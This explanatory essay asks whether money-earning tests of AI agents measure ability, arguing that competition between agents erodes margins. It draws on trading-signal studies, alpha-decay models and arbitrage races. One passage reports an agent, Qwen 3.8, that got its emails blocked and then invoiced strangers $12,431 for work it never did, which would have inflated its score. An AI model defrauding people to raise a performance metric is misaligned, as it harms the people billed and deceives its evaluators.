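# Competition among AI agents and the shrinking profits available to money-earning tests

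## What a money-earning test measures and what it assumes

In a money-earning test, an artificial intelligence (AI) agent receives some capital and an instruction to increase it in a real or simulated market. Its score is the money it has made by the end. An agent is a program that runs on a language model and can take actions such as browsing the web, sending email, opening accounts and paying for things. Unlike most tests of AI ability, a money-earning test has no set questions or answer key.

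An agent's score on a money-earning test depends partly on other people and programs. A shop's revenue depends on the shopkeeper's skill and on how many other shops are nearby, whether a person or an AI agent runs it. If AI agents become more capable, cheaper and more numerous, more of them will pursue the same opportunities and each opportunity may pay less, so an agent's earnings could stay flat or fall even as its ability improves.

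### Suleyman's proposal

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was running the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, proposed the best-known test of this kind in his book *The Coming Wave*. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), a magazine column, describes it again. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a human judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Suleyman thought that language models had almost passed that test, and that passing it was little evidence of what they could achieve. He proposed instead to instruct an AI to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000.

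To do that, an agent would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. A human could still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. In Bloomberg's account of the book, which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes, the agent finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman called a system that could do all this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between current AI and a machine with general human-level ability. He thought it might be as little as two years away.

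Press reports differed on the target. Shin (2023), in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, described turning $100,000 of seed money into $1 million, a gain of $900,000. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* gave the target as a $1 million profit. Suleyman's own phrase, "make $1 million", could also mean $1 million in sales, which a shop can reach while losing money.

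In January 2026 Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, restated the test in a post on X, which Agarwal (2026) reported on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman*, published by telecomlive, quotes the post: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" This wording makes clear that the target is a gain of $900,000. It also drops the retail platform and the deadline, and adds the word "legally". The agent had to sell a product under the 2023 wording, but could presumably trade shares or write software for hire under the new one.

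Without a deadline, a money-earning test needs some other way to subtract what the capital would have earned by itself. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objected that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could probably reach the target, given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 grows tenfold in about 34 years with no intelligence at work. Growing it tenfold in three months is much harder, because the money has to more than double every month.

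### Why money appeals as a yardstick

A money-earning test is attractive partly because it covers many skills at once. An exam in contract law or copywriting tests one skill, but a business fails if any step fails, so a profit is evidence that the agent can do every step and keep its plans coherent over weeks. Suleyman also cared more about whether a system could have a meaningful impact in the world than about intelligence as such. Kenny Easwaran, a commenter at Language Log, defended the test on the same ground, arguing that anything that can *reliably* turn $100,000 into a million will soon amass a great deal of wealth and power.

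A balance is good evidence only if someone checks where the money came from, so Suleyman's sentence needs the word "legally". Money seems hard to fake because a customer who pays gives something up, whereas a model can score well on an exam because the answers were in its training data. But a model can also try to raise its balance by fraud. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then used the payment service Stripe to bill strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but if a few recipients had paid, Qwen's balance would have risen and a scorer who looked only at balances would have ranked it first.

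Language Log itself questioned the test's scope. Plenty of capable people would be bad at launching a product or would decline to try, and a lawyer or a psychologist could as easily define capability as managing a lawsuit or running and publishing an experiment. A low score on this test therefore seems to be weak evidence of low ability in general. Another commenter, Seth, raised the role of luck. Almost all novelty gifts fail and a few make a fortune, so we can learn little from one success without knowing how many failures came before and after it.

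Both objections concern the agent and its luck. Competition raises a separate difficulty, and it needs a few terms from economics.

### One umbrella seller, then two

Suppose a woman buys umbrellas from a wholesaler at $7 each and sells them outside a railway station for $12 on wet afternoons. Her margin, the selling price of one unit minus the cost of supplying it, is $5. Each commuter who would pay more than $7 is an opportunity, meaning a chance to supply something for less than someone will pay for it. On a typical wet afternoon she sells 40 umbrellas and makes $200 after subtracting what they cost her.

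Her economic profit is smaller than that, because it is revenue minus *all* costs. The pitch costs her $20. She could have earned $90 that afternoon doing something else, and the money tied up in umbrellas would have earned a few cents elsewhere (the normal return on capital). That leaves about $90. For an AI agent, the bill for running the model replaces the forgone wages.

The next week a second seller sets up beside her. Economists call this "entry", when new sellers arrive to pursue the same opportunity. The two undercut each other until the price is $9 and the margin is $2. A few more people buy at the lower price, and each seller now sells 25 umbrellas. Her takings above stock cost fall to $50, which does not cover her $110 of other costs, even though she is as good at selling umbrellas as she was the week before.

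Now suppose a shop two streets away sells the same umbrella for $8 while commuters still pay $12 at the station. Anyone can buy umbrellas at the shop, sell them at the station, and keep the difference. Buying and selling the same or equivalent things at different prices is called arbitrage. It tends to close the price gap, because the buying reduces the shop's stock and pushes its price up, while the selling pushes the station price down.

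### The accounting

The same reasoning gives a formula for any agent in any market. Number the opportunities that the agent pursues from 1 to *n*, and treat each as one possible sale or trade. Let *p* be the chance that the agent wins a given opportunity, *m* the margin if it does, and *C* the cost of running the agent, including its fixed fees and the normal return on its capital. Then, on average,

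profit = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ − *C*

An agent that pursues 1,000 possible sales, each with a 10% chance of success and a $5 margin, can expect to make $500 before running costs. A higher price raises the margin *m* but lowers the chance of a sale *p*, and much of running a shop is balancing the two.

No term belongs to the agent alone:

| Term | What the agent influences | What others influence |
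|---|---|---|
| *n*, opportunities pursued | how widely and quickly it searches | what buyers want; how much rivals have already taken |
| *p*, chance of winning each | product, description, speed, asking price | how many rivals there are and how good they are; buyers' tastes |
| *m*, margin on each | design, bargaining with suppliers | rivals' prices; suppliers' prices; the platform's fees |
| *C*, running cost | how much computation it uses | what AI companies charge; interest rates |

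Only the middle column shows capability, meaning what the agent can do under stated conditions. The earnings figure combines both columns into one number.

An earlier trial shows that an agent can build well and still earn nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a small phone app for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. Its engineering impressed the testers, and it made several legitimate improvements to the code. But it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and the app went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue. A programming test would have given the agent some credit for its work, but in the formula its skill at building added almost nothing because *p* was close to zero.

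The cost of running the models is easy to overlook, but it was the largest expense in these trials. The seven agents in the 72-hour experiment had $2,100 of capital between them. They spent about $360 of real money on purchases and about $2,800 on inference (running the models). In the 24-hour trial, the agent's cash fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, yet the headline gives a loss of $447. The cost of the 320.7 million tokens (fragments of text) the model read may account for the difference. A test based only on the bank balance would show a loss of $99.50, while a test of economic profit should show one nearer $447.

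### The arithmetic of a million dollars

At the umbrella seller's original margin of $5, an agent needs 180,000 sales to gain $900,000, or 2,000 a day over a 90-day test. If the margin falls to 50 cents, the same instruction requires 1.8 million sales, or 20,000 a day.

Running costs raise the number of sales needed. The seven agents in the 72-hour experiment each cost about $133 per day in inference, which would come to about $12,000 over 90 days. Almost all of them chose to sit idle most of the time, so a busier agent would probably cost more. Covering $12,000 takes another 2,400 sales at $5, or 24,000 at 50 cents.

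Thin margins also slow the agent's growth, because it starts with only $100,000 and has to grow by reinvesting. If each unit costs $7 and sells for $12, each cycle of buying and selling stock multiplies the capital by about 1.7, and five cycles take it past $1 million. If the unit sells for $7.50, each cycle adds only 7%, and the agent needs 34 of them. Over four months, five cycles allow 24 days each, which is tight but conceivable for goods that a factory has to make and ship, while 34 cycles allow only three and a half days each. A fall in margins can therefore put the target out of reach for an agent of any ability, at least if it has to sell physical goods and cannot borrow.

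### The same agent in two different years

The difficulty is whether the same agent would earn the same amount if it took the same test in two different years. Only the market would differ, since the agent would have the same model, tools and instructions, and the test would have the same capital, deadline and rules.

In an invented example, 400,000 shoppers are looking for a product in the first year, and an agent sells to 45% of them at a margin of $5. It makes 180,000 sales and gains $900,000 before running costs. A year later, four more agents, each as good as the first, sell the same product. If the total number of purchases stays the same, the first agent's share falls to 9% of shoppers, or 36,000 sales. If price-cutting also reduces the margin to $2, the agent gains $72,000, which is 8% of its earlier gain. The agent itself has not changed, but someone who treated earnings as a measure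 of ability would conclude that it had become far worse.

The result could also go the other way, because new buyers may arrive, suppliers may cut their prices, and a fall in the price of AI reduces *C*. We need evidence from actual markets and experiments to know the direction and how far competition removes profit. But Suleyman's own forecast is a reason to expect many sellers to enter. He wrote in 2023 that "eventually nearly everyone will have access to systems like these" and that almost all goals would therefore become more achievable. That is plausible for many goals, but not for winning a customer from other sellers, since five agents cannot all win the same one. A third commenter at Language Log, Chester Draws, argued more bluntly that anyone who solved the problem would be stupid to release the solution.

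One could reply that outcompeting rivals is part of the ability being measured. Even so, earnings from different years would reflect success against different opponents, and comparing them would require some way to hold the opponents fixed.

### Milestone or measurement

Suleyman presents his test as both a milestone and a measure of capability, which are different purposes. In an interview for *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, in the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, he asked, "What would be the first model to make a million dollars?" and called a tenfold return "a pretty good measure of performance and capability". An agent has to reach a milestone only once, but a measure has to be repeatable, so that it can show how capable this year's agent is and how it compares with last year's.

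Diamandis thinks an agent has already passed. In 2024 Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey had released on X, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen and began to promote a joke cryptocurrency, $GOAT. The coin's total market value rose above $800 million and the agent's wallet above $1 million. Suleyman's original wording would exclude this, since there was no product and no retail platform. A large holding of such a coin also can't be sold for its full market value, because selling it pushes the price down. Even if this counts as a pass, it shows only that the agent succeeded once, during a craze it might never encounter again.

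Competition can make a milestone more likely to be reached even as it lowers what each agent can expect to earn, because more agents try and only one has to succeed. If attempts are independent and 100 agents each have a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the number of agents then grows to 1,000 and competition halves each one's chance, that probability rises above 99%.

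A measurement has no such offset. The natural figure to report is the average or median profit over many runs, and any fall in *p* or *m* lowers it directly. A high figure still shows that the agent found buyers and served them at a profit, against whatever rivals were there. A low figure could come from a weak agent, or from a strong agent that arrived after the margin had gone.

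## Trading signals that stop paying when many agents use them

Financial markets provide the clearest evidence of how competition removes a margin, because exchanges record every price and researchers can test the same strategy on different years. The opportunity is a signal, meaning any information that predicts how a price will move. The margin for a trader who buys on a signal is only the part of the move that comes after the purchase.

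### How a signal disappears

Suppose a drug company's shares close at $50, and that evening the company announces a partnership that makes each share worth $51. Some traders have not read or understood the announcement by the next morning, so the shares open at $50.60 and reach $51 only by the close. The 60-cent rise at the open is the initial reaction, and the 40-cent rise during the day is the drift. An agent that reads the announcement overnight, judges it correctly and buys at the open earns the drift of 40 cents a share.

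If many other traders run the same language model on the same news, they all want to buy at the open, and their orders push the opening price up to $50.90. Each then earns 10 cents a share before costs, so nobody makes a profit if trading costs 10 cents a share. A few may then buy in the thin trading before the open, which raises the price even earlier.

The agent reads the announcement as accurately as before and would still get full marks on a quiz about whether the news was good or bad. But *m*, the margin in the profit formula, has fallen from 40 cents to 10 cents before costs, because the delay that the agent profited from has mostly gone.

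### Why some return has to remain

If this process ran to its end, the opening price would contain all the news and no trader would have a reason to read any. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market cannot stay in that state. Gathering information costs money. If prices revealed all of it for free, nobody would pay to gather it. Prices would then contain none of it, and gathering it would become profitable again. They proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only some of what informed traders know, so that those traders earn enough to cover their costs.

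Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset pays *u* = *s* + *ε*, where *s* is the part a trader can learn by paying *c*, and *ε* is the part nobody can know in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when *s* is high. That raises the price, so traders who have not paid can learn something about *s* from the price. They can't learn it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that supply is short.

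As more traders pay for the information, the advantage of having paid shrinks for two reasons. The price reveals more to everyone else, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep switching from one group to the other until both do equally well after the cost *c*. At that point

1 − *r*² = (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

Here *r* is the correlation between the price and *s*, so the left side is the share of the information that the price does not reveal. *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of *s* divided by the variance of *ε*, which is large when much of the payoff is knowable. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5% of the information unrevealed. Halving the cost of information lowers that share to about 5.1%.

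Reading news should therefore earn traders less as it gets cheaper, and language models have made it very cheap. In this model, the remaining return only compensates informed traders for what they spent and for risk, so their economic profit is zero even though their trades make money. An agent that could gather the same information for less than its rivals would presumably keep the difference.

Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove these results for markets in general, but they verified them for one example with normally distributed payoffs and traders who share the same attitude to risk. The model describes where a market settles but not how long that takes, and the timing matters a great deal to someone comparing two years of test results.

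### GPT-4 and the falling return to reading headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), by the University of Florida finance professors Lopez-Lira and Tang, comes closest to measuring one capability in a changing market. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4 one headline at a time and asked whether it was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. "Good" scored 1, "bad" scored −1 and "unknown" scored 0. Each day their simulated strategy bought the shares with positive scores and sold short those with negative scores. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. For news that arrived before 9 a.m., the strategy traded when the market opened and closed its positions at the end of the day.

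The data cover 4,123 US companies and 159,137 combinations of headline, company and date from October 2021 to May 2024. The professors used a single frozen version of GPT-4 throughout, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Its training data ended in September 2021 and so should not have included the outcomes of any of the stories.

GPT-4 interpreted the news well. A trader who bought at the previous evening's close, before the news came out, would have made money on 93% of days and earned an average of 3.06% a day, but nobody could have done that honestly. From the open onwards, when a reader of the news could trade, the strategy made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

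Lopez-Lira and Tang summarise the tradable part with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A high ratio means steady gains. Over the whole period it was 2.97, but it fell in every successive stretch:

| Period | Sharpe ratio, before costs | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.6 to 10.5 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
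| 2023 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

The ranges in the last column come from the rule of thumb that the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about one divided by the square root of the number of years observed.

The model, the prompt and the trading rule were the same in all four periods, so GPT-4 did not get worse. Apart from luck, only the market can have changed. GPT-4's Sharpe ratio was 2.97 over the whole period but only 1.22 in early 2024, which is lower than the older GPT-3.5's 1.66 over the whole period. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 on the whole period and GPT-4 only on early 2024 would have wrongly ranked GPT-3.5 higher.

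Lopez-Lira and Tang offer a theory of why the ratio fell. In their theory, the market price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted towards those who know more. When slow or inattentive traders start to use a good language model, their beliefs move towards the model's assessment, and so does the price. The strategy earns the gap between that assessment and the price, so it earns less as more traders share the assessment.

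### How much of the fall competition explains

The authors call this evidence suggestive and concede that changing market conditions could also have contributed. There are good reasons for the caution.

The timing is one reason to doubt that crowding caused the decline. The largest single drop in the Sharpe ratio, from 6.54 to 3.68, happened between late 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have used GPT-4 to trade. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang note that GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022 and that another study found a sharp rise in hedge funds' use of generative AI that year, so some crowding by weaker models is possible. But the 6.54 figure comes from a single quarter, which is too short to estimate a Sharpe ratio reliably.

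Without that quarter, the decline runs from 3.68 to 1.22, and its timing fits the spread of language models much better. The statistical evidence is no stronger, though, because the drop of 2.46 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. It could plausibly be due to chance, as could the earlier drop. Only the whole fall, from 6.54 to 1.22, is large enough (about 2.1 standard errors) to make chance an unlikely explanation, and more than half of it came before OpenAI released GPT-4.

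Another possible explanation is that later information leaked into GPT-4's training data, which would inflate the early results but not the later ones. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, the opposite of what a leak would produce.

Trading costs do not explain the decline, because all of these ratios exclude them, but they determine whether a trader would have made any profit. Before costs, the strategy gained about 700% over the whole period. With a cost of 0.05% to buy and sell a position, it gained over 300%; at 0.10% it gained a little over 100%, and at 0.20% it lost money. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day and paid on both the shares it bought and the shares it shorted, so small costs added up quickly. A cost of 0.10% cut the overall Sharpe ratio from 2.97 to 1.29. If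 returns were about as volatile in 2024, the same cut would have pushed that year's ratio below zero, so a trader with ordinary costs would have lost money even though the strategy was still profitable before costs.

The drift was also much stronger in small companies. A one-step improvement in GPT-4's score was associated with an estimated 0.09 percentage points of extra return in larger companies and about 0.49 in the smallest ones. After bad news, the shares of the largest third of companies did not drift at all. This pattern is what one would expect if competition removes the profit, because fewer professionals find small stocks worth trading.

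### What happened to published signals before language models

Trading signals were losing value to imitators long before chatbots were available. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns, using a portfolio built on each. It compares each portfolio's return during the period covered by the original study with its returns afterward, both before and after the study was published.

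Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had returned 10% a year would return 7.4% between the end of the data and publication, and 4.2% after publication. The first drop can be explained by researchers searching through many variables and finding some that worked only by chance, and so would not keep working. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that such searching could account for, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the signal from the publication and acted on it.

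This comparison is more reliable than the GPT-4 result because it averages over 97 signals with different publication dates, so a single odd year has much less influence. It also fits the idea of entry, since returns fell most for the signals that originally earned the most, as one would expect if the best opportunities attract the most rivals. Returns stayed higher in stocks that were hard to trade or whose prices moved sharply for company-specific reasons, where arbitrageurs face higher costs and more risk. On average, 42% of the original return remained after publication, which is compatible with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument but does not prove it.

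Some of the later decline in the GPT-4 result may be an ordinary publication effect, because Lopez-Lira and Tang put their first version online on 6 April 2023, in the middle of their sample, with the prompt and the trading rule included. Imitation would still be the cause, but the imitators would include readers of this well-known paper as well as the wider population of people using language models.

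McLean and Pontiff also found that after a signal was published, its returns became more correlated with those of other published signals, probably because the same investors had begun trading on many of them together. When many traders use the same language model, they may behave alike from the start.

### Shared models and the half-life of a signal

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put this likeness at the centre of a model of AI trading. ("Alpha" is traders' word for excess return, the return above what the risk taken would normally earn.) Each AI trader in their model sees the truth with an error, and the error has a shared part and a private part:

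what the trader sees = truth + *ρ* × shared error + √(1 − *ρ*²) × private error

The shared error comes from common training data and similar model designs. Its weight, *ρ*, ranges from 0, where the traders err independently, to 1, where they all get the same reading. Meng and Chen set it at 0.6, which means that 36% of the variance in each trader's error is shared if the shared and individual errors are equally large. The more alike their readings are, the more often the traders want the same shares at the same time, and the faster they use up the return the signal predicts. Adding more traders also does not average out the mistakes they share.

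Trading agents in a real market can all run the same model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, in a market of 12 joke coins. All of them ran Qwen3-235B. Their owners had given them different settings and strategy instructions, so their trades may have differed, but they shared any tendencies of the underlying model.

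Meng and Chen's main result is a formula for the half-life of a signal, the time in which it loses half its excess return:

*h* = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*)

In Meng and Chen's model, *θ* is the rate at which a trading signal would fade without AI traders, and *δ* is the extra rate that AI traders add by crowding into it. This extra rate grows with the number of institutions, the share of them that use AI and the correlation *ρ* between their signals. Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by 0.012).

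With 70% of institutions using AI and *ρ* at 0.6, the half-life in the model is about 18 months. That requires a total decay rate of 0.693 / 18 = 0.0385 a month, so crowding must add about 0.027, more than twice the original rate. After three years, a signal would keep 65% of its value without crowding and 25% with it. If the traders' models were only half as alike and nothing else changed, *δ* would halve and the half-life would be about 27 months. At full adoption with identical signals, institutions in the model spend heavily on AI and earn a net excess return of zero.

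The 18-month figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it. Meng and Chen write of "empirical validation", but their tests are simulations tuned to patterns in real filings and returns. For instance, their finding that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024 describes simulated portfolios. They took the baseline value of *θ* from McLean and Pontiff's evidence on how signals fade after publication, but competitors caused part of that fading. The 58-month half-life therefore already includes the effect of human competition, and a signal that no one else had found might last far longer.

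In the GPT-4 results, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by two thirds between mid-2022 and spring 2024, a half-life of about 13 months. This is roughly similar to Meng and Chen's figure, but the comparison is crude because the Sharpe ratios are so uncertain that a half-life of several years would also fit them.

### Tests on data from 2025 and 2026

If language models' trading has been removing the profits they could earn, newer tests should find little profit left, but many of those tests are too weak to show whether this has happened. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that half of the trading tests deducted no costs. When the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, almost none of the papers controlled for it, so apparent predictions could have been memorized share prices.

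Luck also complicates ranking agents by returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran pairs of agents that used the same model and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's chance choices. The agents in each pair finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang's benchmark shows the agents each headline only after the minute of its publication. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang took the headlines away. Their earnings came mostly from moving with the market as a whole, which traders call beta.

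*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether trading on news is still profitable. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and trading rules before they had access to the share prices for January to July 2026. They tested three commercial models and one called Laya-Fin, which they had trained further on news and returns from 2024 and 2025. At 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before the US market opens, every model received news about companies in the S&P 500 index, with the names and all price moves removed, and estimated how each share would perform.

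They scored the estimates against the overnight move and the move from the open to the close, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering of the shares and 0 for a useless one. The commercial models scored between 0.074 and 0.077 on the overnight move. Even scores this small add up over many shares. The fifth of shares that one model rated highest beat the fifth it rated lowest by 0.81 of a typical day's move. The same models scored between −0.001 and 0.002 on the move after the open, the only part a trader buying at the open could earn. None of the strategies fixed in advance showed a reliable profit after trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

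This split comes close to separating what a model can do from what it earns. The same estimates line up with how the market received the news but earn nothing, because the price has already moved by 9:30. Memory may have raised the commercial models' overnight scores. Those models came out in October 2026, after the test period, and when Dehkordi and colleagues asked them to pick the hidden company out of four candidates, they were right 62% to 74% of the time. However, an untuned version of Laya that could barely identify the companies showed the same split on a smaller scale, so memory is unlikely to be the full explanation.

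The comparison with earlier years is also uncertain. The S&P 500 contains only large companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found no drift among large companies after bad news in 2021 to 2024. The profit missing in 2026 may therefore have disappeared years earlier, perhaps before language models arrived. Showing a decline would require running one model on the same kinds of shares in both periods.

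Laya-Fin's correlation with the whole day's move was 0.055 in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.065 in the fourth, then 0.020 in the first seven months of 2026. This drop could be due to how the model was selected rather than to competition. Dehkordi and colleagues chose Laya-Fin as their main model because of its fourth-quarter score, and the winner of any noisy contest tends to do worse next time, even if the market hasn't changed. A starker example comes from their exploratory work, where trading conditions that had produced Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the 2025 data failed on the 2026 data. McLean and Pontiff could set a limit on this effect because they had years of data between discovery and publication. A test that picks this year's best agent and runs it again next year has no data from such an interval.

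*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) tests a strategy that uses Llama-2 to turn news into lists of numbers representing its meaning, then predicts returns from those numbers. The paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.57 over 2023 to 2025, a period after the model's training data ended in September 2022. With only 35 months of data after the cutoff, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.7, but even the low end is well above zero. Llama-2 was old and freely available by 2025, so this result is evidence against the idea that news signals found with a common model soon stop being profitable. However, the strategy is more elaborate than asking a chatbot whether a headline is good or bad, so fewer traders may have been using it.

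A live experiment in Spain also supports this. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper of the Spanish securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. The strategy bought the top five and shorted the bottom five. Portfolios based on a simple question that a casual investor might type beat the index by 0.35% a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin was 2.24% with a detailed prompt that specified financial measures and weights, and 3.04% when a human expert also checked the answers and had the models correct their mistakes.

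Grossman and Stiglitz would expect something like this. Anyone can type the simple question with almost no effort, and it earns nothing, while the versions that take expertise and time earn a return. However, the proportion of correct predictions hardly differed between the three methods (55%, 58% and 57%), so the large differences in return must depend on a few shares at the top and bottom of each ranking, over only ten months. The expert reviews could also run past the first trading day of the month, when the portfolios notionally bought their shares. The models had instructions to use only earlier information, but a reviewer might already have seen how prices had moved.

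*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest, begun in November 2025, in which each agent started with $10,000 in simulated money and traded US shares every hour. Models that could explain finance very well often failed to trade profitably. The paper calls this mismatch the "Capabilities-Performance Paradox" and attributes it to poor analysis of events. Poor analysis surely explains some cases, since Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk caught models using the wrong company's accounts and misreading basic ratios. But sound analysis would often have produced the same disappointing balance in a market where the overnight price already reflected the news.

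## Arbitrage races and the cost of winning them

A trading signal fades because the traders who act on it move the price. Other opportunities keep their full value however many traders compete for them, but only the first to arrive gets anything. Suppose a share trades at $50.00 on one exchange and $50.02 on another, and 1,000 shares are available at each price. The fastest trader buys on one exchange, sells on the other and keeps $20. If ten more traders compete, the winner still collects $20, so the margin *m* in the profit formula stays the same. Competition lowers *p*, the chance of winning, and raises costs, *C*, because each trader pays for anything that might make it faster.

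### How a contest uses up its prize

The standard model of such a race comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. A prize is worth *V*, and each of *n* contestants decides how much to spend on winning it. Nobody gets that money back. A contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so one that contributes a fifth of the total wins a fifth of the time. If it spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, it can expect to make

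*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

Another dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to the first term. That stops being true when *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² falls to 1. If all the contestants are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* shows that each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Each wins one contest in *n* and keeps *V*/*n*² on average. For a prize of $100,000:

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to keep |
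|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $4,750 | $95,000 | $250 |

With ten contestants, the winner finishes $91,000 ahead and the other nine lose $9,000 each. A money-earning test that ran one agent once would have a 90% chance of recording a loss, even though the agent was as good as its rivals.

The model assumes that contestants know the size of the prize and the number of rivals, care only about their average result, and can all buy a better chance at the same rate. It also holds the number of contestants fixed. If anyone can enter but entry costs $1,000 on top of other spending, an eleventh contestant would expect to make only $826 before the entry fee and would stay out. Entry stops at ten, and nobody makes an economic profit.

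Suppose instead that there are two contestants and one pays half as much for each unit of speed. Each spends about $22,200, but the one with lower costs gets twice the speed. It wins two contests out of three and keeps about $44,400 on average, while its rival keeps about $11,100. A contestant whose program is twice as fast for the same money has the same advantage.

Assuming that a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to its spending suits a race with some luck in it. If the fastest contestant always wins, equal contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. If one contestant can buy the same speed for half what its rivals pay, it keeps half the prize on average after costs, and its rivals keep nothing.

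### Races between stock-market traders

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) used millisecond-level exchange data to study the price gaps these firms compete to exploit. Two of the products they examined, a futures contract called ES and a fund called SPY, follow the S&P 500 share index. Their prices move together over minutes, but when the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to catch up. A program that detects the jump can sell the futures and buy the fund at its old price.

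These gaps closed much faster as traders bought better equipment. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of the research, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. This makes sense because the size of a gap depends on how far the futures price jumped, and speed only affects who collects the profit. A program that took 50 milliseconds would have caught many gaps in 2005 and almost none in 2011.

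Budish and his co-authors blame this race on the exchanges' rule of handling orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Someone is always first under this rule, even when everyone sees the same news at the same moment. They proposed that exchanges instead hold auctions at fixed intervals, such as every second. Arriving a millisecond earlier would then rarely matter, and traders would have to offer a better price to win, so competition would again reduce *m*.

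Ordinary market data include completed trades but not failed attempts, so they don't show who lost each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including orders that arrived too late. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

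The stock of each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A typical race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Even so, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses.

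The messages don't include what those firms spend on cables, computers and engineers, so the study cannot confirm that racing uses up the prize. If six equal firms behaved like Tullock's contestants, together they would spend about 83% of it.

An agent that runs on a language model could not compete in these races directly. A language model usually takes at least a few tenths of a second to begin an answer, which is tens of thousands of times longer than a typical race. The agent would have to write a conventional trading program and rent a fast connection for it. Even a well-written program might lose to one with a faster connection.

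### Paying for priority on a blockchain

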